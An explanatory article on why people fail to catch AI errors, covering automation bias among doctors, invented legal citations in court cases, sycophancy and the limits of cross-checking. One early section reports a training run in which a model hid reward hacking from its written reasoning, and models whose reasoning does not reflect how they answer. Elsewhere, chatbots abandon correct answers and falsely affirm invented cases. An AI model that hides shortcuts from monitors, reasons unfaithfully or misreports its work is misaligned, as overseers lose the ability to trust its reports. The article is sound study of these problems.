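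The Slaw column warns that lawyers are especially exposed because they are used to judging a conclusion partly by the reasoning behind it. If the reasons an AI system gives are true and support its conclusion, a lawyer can rely on them whether or not they produced the answer. But those reasons don't help predict what the system will do next. A recruiter who asks why a chatbot ranked an applicant low may get a sensible paragraph about experience, even though the applicant's surname made the difference. Knowing a lot about recruitment won't reveal this, because the explanation is sensible, but submitting the same application under several surnames might.

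### Written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning models write out their working, and developers search it for signs of misconduct. This working is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards because it can affect the answer, but training can make it less informative.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run in which the scoring had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so the results do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. The researchers were looking for reward hacking, or earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task.

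Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the behaviour was improving when it was getting worse. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that scoring the reasoning caused the model to mention them less.

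OpenAI found a different problem with GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning may not show how it reached an answer. In one test, researchers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. Among reasoning texts of similar length, Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can also solve more problems than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

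Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. Astra could not secretly solve hard mathematical problems while its visible work was about something else, so when a problem needs long working, that working still has to appear somewhere. Records of actions are often better evidence. In one OpenAI test, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught every case in which Astra exploited a planted security weakness, probably because the actions revealed it. Actions are less revealing when a model does a task badly, since the record may look the same whether or not the failure was deliberate.

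### The belief that a system understands or cares

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA to imitate a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. Judith Simon writes in her essay for the Blog of the APA that users credited it with intelligence and empathy even when they knew it was a simple program. Their reaction made Weizenbaum one of the earliest critics of AI.

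Telling people that they are talking to software therefore does not remove this belief. Users of companion chatbots usually know that the companion is software, but some still come to feel that it understands and cares about them. Simon writes that some users have killed themselves after taking such systems for friends or therapists.

Simon regards the belief as a form of deception, because current systems only simulate empathy and consciousness. The essay draws on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and people outside the room wrongly think he understands. Simon applies the point to therapy, where a patient expects the therapist to have a certain attitude towards them as well as to say suitable things, and a chatbot may supply the words without the attitude. Simon concedes that strict behaviourists,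 who think only behaviour matters in therapy, could accept a chatbot as a full substitute for a therapist.

Others think the question of AI minds is open. Searle's argument has been controversial for decades, and a common reply is that even if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rules and room might. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers thought it unlikely that the models of the time were conscious, but took seriously the possibility that their successors could be. Shi and colleagues treat whether machines have minds as unresolved and set the question aside.

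If the question is open, Simon's "merely simulate" is too confident, but a weaker version of the argument still holds. Models learn from text by people who have feelings, so a model is likely to produce "I care about you" in an intimate conversation whether or not it feels anything. The sentence is therefore very weak evidence of care. A denial is weak evidence too, because a developer can just as easily train a model to produce "I have no feelings".

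Developers can reduce the harm without settling the question. Under OpenAI's policy, its models should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. For users it believes are under 18, it also trains them to avoid romantic role-play and not to present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. It tests for emotional reliance in long simulated conversations, because problems may appear only after many messages.

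Some of what an AI companion writes can still be checked. If it writes "I was worrying about you all night," the company's records would show whether any process connected with that user ran overnight. If none did, the sentence is false under any theory of the mind. If one did, the records would show what it computed, but neither an engineer nor a psychologist could currently tell from them whether the AI felt anything.

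## Checks that fail to catch the error

If the man with the sore knee asks "Are you sure?" and Dana answers yes, he will probably believe the advice more firmly, even if it is wrong.

A check can fail at any of five steps: deciding to check, choosing what to check, choosing a source that doesn't share the reply's errors, reading that source correctly, and acting on the result.

| Step | How it might fail for him |
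|---|---|
| Deciding to check | The reply looks fine, so he takes the tablets |
| Choosing what to check | He confirms that the 2021 trial exists, but not that anyone read his medication list |
| Choosing an independent source | He asks another chatbot trained on much the same text |
| Reading it correctly | The lisinopril leaflet warns about "NSAIDs", and he doesn't know that ibuprofen is one |
| Acting on the result | He understands the warning but decides that a week can't hurt |

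One failed step is enough to let the error through. If someone gets each of five steps right nine times in ten, and the steps are independent, the whole check works only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

### Who checks, and what prompts them

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people who matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% said it never does.

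The researchers also asked an open-ended question about whether, why and how people check the results. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, mostly search engines and websites, and a few compared several AI tools. People who did not check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted AI (in one case "because it has access to the entire internet"), or that checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

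These self-reports probably overstate how much people check. The question came right after others about AI's mistakes, which may have made checking seem like the respectable answer. A yes also gives little information about what the person did to check.

People who say they always check AI output can be wrong, and a survey would still count them as always checking. In a 2025 Delaware case described by the law firm Morris James (2025), a man without a lawyer used AI to draft a motion and insisted to the court that he had confirmed every citation, but some of the cited authorities did not exist.

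Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States, all of whom said they had received deceptive answers. They most often reported oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (47%), followed by factual inaccuracies (40%), while 16% reported fabricated stories. As with Shoufan and Esmaeil's students, these figures cover only the errors that people noticed, and 8.6% of participants said they always verified ChatGPT's answers.

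The researchers then interviewed 12 of these users in early 2024. One of them, a university lecturer, started checking answers only after noticing a mistake. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents had also become distrustful after getting bad answers, while others had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the tool. If people start checking because they have caught an error, the people least able to notice errors will start last.

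Two interviewees said they found it hard to verify answers on subjects they didn't know. One of them, a solicitor, was the only interviewee who checked nearly every answer in detail, but he said that on unfamiliar subjects he felt "incompetent" and would take ChatGPT's response "as the truth". Two people are slim evidence, but the difficulty is easy to understand, because someone new to a subject may not know which source to open or which sentence in an answer to doubt.

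In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The researchers warn that such users may skip the check when an answer contains only errors they can't spot. Nine of Zhan and colleagues' interviewees decided whether to check based on how much was at stake. This rule is better because it doesn't require them to notice anything wrong. For example, someone may be unable to tell that an AI's advice about a drug is bad, but they know they are about to take the drug.

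Reminding people that AI makes mistakes may not add much, since most already know. Respondents in Kelley and colleagues' study disliked general warnings and preferred instructions to check the results, and some wanted to be told how.

### Asking the same model again

Some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students checked an answer by going back to the same model. Asking "Are you sure?" adds no new evidence unless the product looks something up, and the model is still working from text that contains the earlier mistake. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own, which is another reason to expect the model to say yes.

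A model may also abandon a correct answer because the user sounds doubtful. This may result from sycophancy, which *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes as a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs instead of the truth. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues challenged the answers of ten models, all now old, on seven tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%.

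When Zhan and colleagues' interviewees tried to correct ChatGPT, five saw no improvement, and four saw improvement only after giving it explicit guidance. Asking again is more promising when it brings in new information. The user might supply the error message from a program that would not run, or the product might open the official drug leaflet, which the user can also open.

### Asking a second model

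Agreement between two models is worth something if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being true, and a second model endorses 95% of true claims and a share *f* of false ones. If it endorses this claim, the probability that the claim is true becomes

0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × f)

If a claim has a 90% chance of being true, and a second model endorses 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the second model's agreement raises that chance to 97.7%. If shared errors lead it to endorse 70% of false claims, its agreement raises the chance to only 92.4%. If it endorses 95% of false claims, the same rate as for true ones, its agreement leaves the chance at 90%.

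Of 1,000 such claims, 100 are false. The first version of the second model tells the user "yes, that's correct" for 20 of them, and the version with shared errors gives the same answer for 70.

Disagreement between the models is more useful than agreement. If the second model rejects the claim, the probability that it is true falls from 90% to 36% in the first case and to 60% in the second. Either drop is a good reason to look further. Asking another chatbot is therefore a reasonable way to find doubtful claims, though its agreement is weak evidence that a claim is true.

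Models can share errors because they learn from much of the same writing. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested several early models on 817 questions. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and its false answers often mimicked popular misconceptions. A misconception common on the web can reach any model trained on web text, whichever company built the model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure shows that a second model is far from an independent check, but it does not measure *f*, since choosing the same wrong answer differs from endorsing a false statement.

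### Relying on the model's explanation

People often ask a model why its answer is right and judge the answer by the explanation. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 people recruited online. Each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection of statements that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool others.

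One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search program had found for each claim. A third saw each claim with a short explanation by GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, which had been given the same passages. The verdicts in the explanations were correct for 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | Correct, all claims | Correct when GPT-3.5 was right | Correct when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Minutes per claim |
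|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% | Not given |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

ChatGPT's explanations saved time and, on average, helped people as much as the passages did. But when an explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they do not seem to have suspected a problem. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

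Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One group saw the model's arguments for and against the claim side by side. Another saw the model's explanation together with the passages. Both groups relied less on wrong explanations, but neither was more accurate overall than the people who read only the passages.

The researchers concluded that reading the passages was still more reliable. That depends partly on how often the model is right. If it were right on 95% of claims, and people responded to right and wrong explanations as they did in 2023, those reading explanations would judge 84% of claims correctly (0.95 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 0.35), compared with 78% for those reading passages. A more accurate model could therefore make explanations the better choice on average, while its remaining errors stayed just as persuasive.

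A more recent experiment suggests that persuasiveness is still a poor guide to truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model shifted average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it.

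Arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief than arguing for it did, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. The experiment does not show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people, because the researchers told the model to mislead people. It does show that someone can find a conversation informative and still come away with less accurate beliefs.

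### Searching the web

Searching can fail even when the right source appears. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims. If people had read that evidence perfectly and guessed on the rest, they would have been right about 91% of the time:

0.815 + 0.185 × 0.5 ≈ 0.91

People judged the claims correctly 73% of the time. Much of the lost accuracy must therefore have come from mistakes in reading. Checking each claim required at least two separate sentences from Wikipedia, which people had to find in ten long paragraphs.

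An online search may find pages that repeat the error. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged news articles. Searching online to evaluate a false article made people more likely to believe it, mainly among those whose searches returned low-quality sources. Dubious sites may cover a new false story before reliable ones do, so the first pages a person finds may support it.

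These experiments used false news, but the same thing can happen with chatbot answers. If the man types Dana's advice into a search engine, the first result may be an AI summary with the same mistake. Further down, he may find several health sites that copied one another, which together are little better evidence than a single site.

An independent source has its own basis for an answer. The official leaflet for lisinopril draws on evidence about the drug, and a pharmacist can ask about his kidneys, so neither relies on Dana for the answer.

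### Using an AI-text detector to judge truth

Some people might paste a doubtful answer into an AI-text detector and take "human" to mean "true". Even a perfect detector could not help them, because it only identifies whether AI wrote the text. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 140 are wrong, the detector flags all 1,000, and 14% of the flagged answers are wrong, the same share as before the check. The detector would also label a falsehood written by a person "human".

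A detector's flag can still be a reason to look closer. A judge who learns that AI wrote part of a legal argument has good reason to look up the cases it cites, given how often AI has invented them. But someone still has to read the cases, because a detector can raise doubts about who wrote the argument but can't show what the law says, as Brinsa points out in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026).

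### The case that could not be found

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline after a serving cart hit his knee, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised for about 30 years, but in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine".

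Judge Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) includes the prompts that Schwartz, a lawyer for the plaintiff, gave ChatGPT. He first told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. He then asked for cases that supported this, and ChatGPT invented them. A colleague read the resulting court filing for style and signed it without looking up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

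Schwartz did check one case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, by typing its citation into a legal search, and he could not find it. It isn't clear whether he did this before the first filing or only before he later gave the court what he said were excerpts from the decisions. The source was suitable and the result was correct, but he did not act on it. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get, and "never thought it could be made up".

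If someone gives an explanation no chance at all, no evidence can raise it above zero. A little doubt would have been enough. Suppose Schwartz had thought there was a 5% chance that ChatGPT had invented the case, and that a search misses 2% of real published decisions. After the failed search, the chance of invention would have been

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.72

He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. He first implied that this answer had reassured him before he filed the papers. He later said that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the cases were fake, and that he took the answer as confirmation that ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel treated the changing story as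 evidence of bad faith.

By then, other people had checked the cases for him. The airline's lawyers had reported in March that they could not find most of them, and Judge Castel had ordered copies in April. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers who cited the cases had told the truth at either point. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that they had to pay $5,000.

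### The correction that kept the error

In January 2026, lawyers in a Delaware dispute over legal fees told the court that the other side's brief contained invented citations, quotations and statements of law. The lawyer who signed the brief admitted the next day that he had used AI to revise it without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version.

An order by Vice Chancellor Lori Will in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026) describes a correction that removed the quotation marks from invented statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the correction still cited a 2002 case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that people who manage a company nearly always have financial interests aligned with the company's. That principle does not appear in the decision, which is about using company money for personal benefit.

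Removing the quotation marks fixed the false quotation but left the more serious error, which is that the cited case, though real, does not support the claim. It also made that error harder to find, because searching the decision for the quoted words would no longer expose it.

The lawyer then complained that his opponents should have raised the problem with him before telling the court. He insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. Will ordered him to explain why he had kept the flawed statements and to say whether he had personally reviewed the decisions before filing the correction.

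Brinsa reports that in November the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself but did not penalise his firm, which had a policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had left checking the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and had not rechecked them afterwards. The court did not send him on an AI ethics course because he had already completed several and led the firm's own training.

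## How far professional knowledge and training protect people

Single cases like the Delaware lawyer's cannot show how often trained professionals accept wrong output. Researchers can measure this by giving professionals some wrong AI advice and counting how often they follow it. Most of these experiments involve doctors.

### Doctors who received planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. The researchers gave half the doctors error-free recommendations and put errors into three of the six recommendations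 shown to the other half.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If those doctors diagnosed the sound cases as well as the first group did, their accuracy on the flawed cases was only

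2 × 76.1% − 90.5% = 61.7%

The doctors did not simply copy the advice, or they would have got nearly all the flawed cases wrong. But the trial cannot show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none, because no group worked without AI, or how much the course helped, because there was no untrained group.

### Experience

The clearest figures on experience come from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggested ratings. The radiologists believed these came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

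| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got most of those mammograms wrong. The suggestions were simple ratings, so the percentages may not apply to written answers from a language model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to check.

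Wrong advice does less damage when it is rare. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI system that interprets images. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of these the pathologist adopted its error and became less accurate. Those 12 were 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those where the AI was wrong.

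Doctors may also behave differently in a clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A program could hardly tell the two sets apart, so the doctors do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but this does not show that they would have caught a wrong one.

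### How citations changed doctors' minds

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that is built on the language model Llama-4 Scout and cites guideline or textbook passages with its answers. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions unaided. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers did not plant the errors in CORA's answers.

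The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question a second time. The table covers the questions that only the doctor or only CORA got right at first.

| The doctor's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
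| At least one passage supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No passage supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These doctors considered the evidence and usually acted on it, but they misread it. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, so they needed to use their knowledge of dermatology to judge what the passage proved as well as what it was about.

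The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations, so some doctors may have judged a passage supportive because they already found the answer convincing.

### Why experts accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or other evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to watch will look less closely at the one that seems to be working.

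Time pressure would make this worse. The Pakistani trial's registration, listed by Veeva, suggests that doctors may put efficiency before thoroughness, tire during long shifts, or feel less responsible when a machine shares the decision. These causes are plausible, but the trial did not test them. Both groups had 75 minutes, so the trial cannot show whether more time would have helped.

Accepting the advice may also be reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI 95%, their errors are independent, and they disagree about a case in which one of them is right. The chance that the AI is the one who is right is

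(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 83%

Without any other clue, the doctor should defer. But if the AI is right only 70% of the time, as in the last 40 mammograms of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the same calculation gives 37%, and the doctor should not defer. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and did not know that the error rate would rise, so the experiment partly measured sensible trust in a tool whose reliability had changed. That trust does not excuse all of the errors, because the radiologists could also look at the mammograms.

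Another explanation is that people who rely on AI lose the practice they need to judge it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports this worry about trainees, citing mostly opinion pieces and surveys. Loss of practice cannot explain the difference between the two groups in Pakistan, since random assignment should have made their skills similar. It could still make doctors more vulnerable to wrong advice over the years, but only a study lasting years could show this.

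### Rejecting right advice

Experts can also lose accuracy by ignoring correct AI answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors (26 fully trained, 24 residents) from family, internal and emergency medicine. Each had 60 minutes for up to six written cases. All could use ordinary reference sources, and some could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than AI alone.

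In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors lost more right answers by rejecting CORA's correct advice than by accepting its wrong advice. Doctors who were wrong at first failed to adopt CORA's right answer 61 times, and doctors who were right at first switched 17 times when CORA was wrong. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found both errors among doctors working on hormone disorders. One reason doctors reject an AI's conclusion, according to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), is that they often cannot see how the evidence led to it.

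The better AI gets, the more people lose by rejecting its output. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts, which decides what to ask, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results arrive.

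| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The study compared the doctors with the system but did not test what happens when doctors can overrule it. If these doctors had replaced all the system's diagnoses on the very hard cases with their own, accuracy on those cases would have fallen from 83% to 36%.

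The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. Dmytro Sizov (2026) notes in a Ukrainian news report on the study that they worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle such cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

### When overriding helps

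Whether an expert should overrule an AI depends on how well the expert can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the share of its wrong answers that the expert corrects (the hit rate), and *f* the share of its right answers that the expert replaces with wrong ones (the false alarm rate). Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × h − a × f

A doctor with the same skill can improve on one AI's answers and worsen those of a more accurate AI. Suppose the doctor corrects 60% of wrong answers and changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones. If the AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, the doctor corrects 6 errors and introduces 4.5, a small net gain. If the AI gets 95 right, the doctor corrects 3 errors and introduces 4.75, a net loss.

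Chanda and colleagues' counts allow the same calculation for real doctors. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions. The doctors' final answers were wrong in 67 of those, so *f* was about 10%. They were right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, so *h* was about 34%. The doctors therefore finished with 36 fewer right answers than if they had copied CORA every time:

644 − 67 + 31 = 608

Copying CORA would have given the doctors 87.5% accuracy instead of 82.6%. At the same rates, their judgement would have improved accuracy only if CORA had been right less than about 76% of the time.

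On MAI-DxO's very hard cases, a doctor who changed 10% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones would have to correct 49% of its wrong diagnoses to keep overall accuracy the same. That seems unlikely for doctors who solved 36% of all the cases, though a specialist might do it.

The formula counts all errors equally, but a doctor who introduces errors into several harmless answers and stops one fatal prescription may still do more good than harm.

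### Members of the public with medical questions

The doctors in most of these experiments read a prepared case, but a patient has to decide what to tell the chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 British adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant imagined being the patient in a scenario written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They named the conditions they considered and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

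The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

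People using the models chose the right action about as often as the control group, and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

Much of the loss happened during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, often because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

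People then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions people listed in their answers, which is hardly better than choosing at random. People could choose this poorly without distrusting AI, because someone without medical knowledge may not know which symptom matters or which suggestion fits it.

These models are old, and newer ones may generate better questions. The participants were also acting out a script, so people with real symptoms might describe them differently. The man with the sore knee still wouldn't think to mention his kidneys unless he knew they mattered.

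### Courses and warnings

*Generative AI Literacy* (Annapureddy, Fornaroli and Gatica-Perez, 2024) lists twelve competencies that users need, from basic knowledge of AI to prompt writing, ethics and law. The list is a framework for teaching, not evidence that people who learn these things catch more errors. In the Pakistani trial, doctors who had taken a 20-hour course still followed wrong advice, though untrained doctors might have done worse.

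People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), a study by Fernandes and colleagues. Participants used AI to help them solve logic problems from the American law school admission test, and they overestimated their scores. This correlation does not show that learning about AI caused the misjudgement, but users who feel well informed may see less need to check the AI's answers.

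A general warning that AI makes mistakes does not identify them, so it may make people doubt right and wrong answers alike. Suppose a warning leads the doctor whose AI is right in 90 of 100 cases to correct 70% of its wrong answers but also change 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. The doctor now corrects 7 errors and adds 9, so a gain of 1.5 right answers has become a loss of 2.

### Practice with feedback

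Practice could help people tell right answers from wrong ones if they find out which were right. Training with practice questions helped people recognise faces made by a particular image generator. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study never learned whether CORA had been right, and in ordinary work a doctor may find out weeks later or never.

Medical schools have begun to try such exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. The paper notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited. A useful trial would test students on new cases months later and count the correct chatbot answers they rejected as well as the wrong ones they caught.

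### Displayed uncertainty

The best evidence for a remedy comes from a trial that marked doubtful answers individually. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. In three cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models.

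The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light may also work less well in practice, because the researchers planted the errors in the trial. Other models may easily detect planted errors but share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, in which case the light would be green for a wrong answer.

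Explanations of AI outputs are a less dependable remedy. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate, even when the doctors were shown a visual explanation.

### Dividing the checks

Another approach is to give each check to someone with the right expertise. Suppose a set of chatbot answers contains 10 dosing errors and 10 invented references. A pharmacist catches 80% of the dosing errors but only 10% of the invented references, because she concentrates on the medicine. A librarian catches 90% of the references and none of the dosing errors. If they work independently, the expected number of errors caught is

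| Reviewers | Dosing errors | Invented references | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pharmacists | 9.6 | 1.9 | 11.5 of 20 |
| A pharmacist and a librarian | 8.0 | 9.1 | 17.1 of 20 |

The numbers are invented, but the scientists who judged answers about their own papers had a similar blind spot. Few looked at the references until a checklist prompted them to. The five frequent AI users who detected AI-written articles did better as a group because they noticed different things.

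Neither study tested a team of different specialists at work. People in such a team may assume that somebody else has checked a claim, as some of the sanctioned lawyers seem to have done. Dividing the work is therefore safer if each person records which claims they checked and against what source, so that colleagues can see which claims still need checking.
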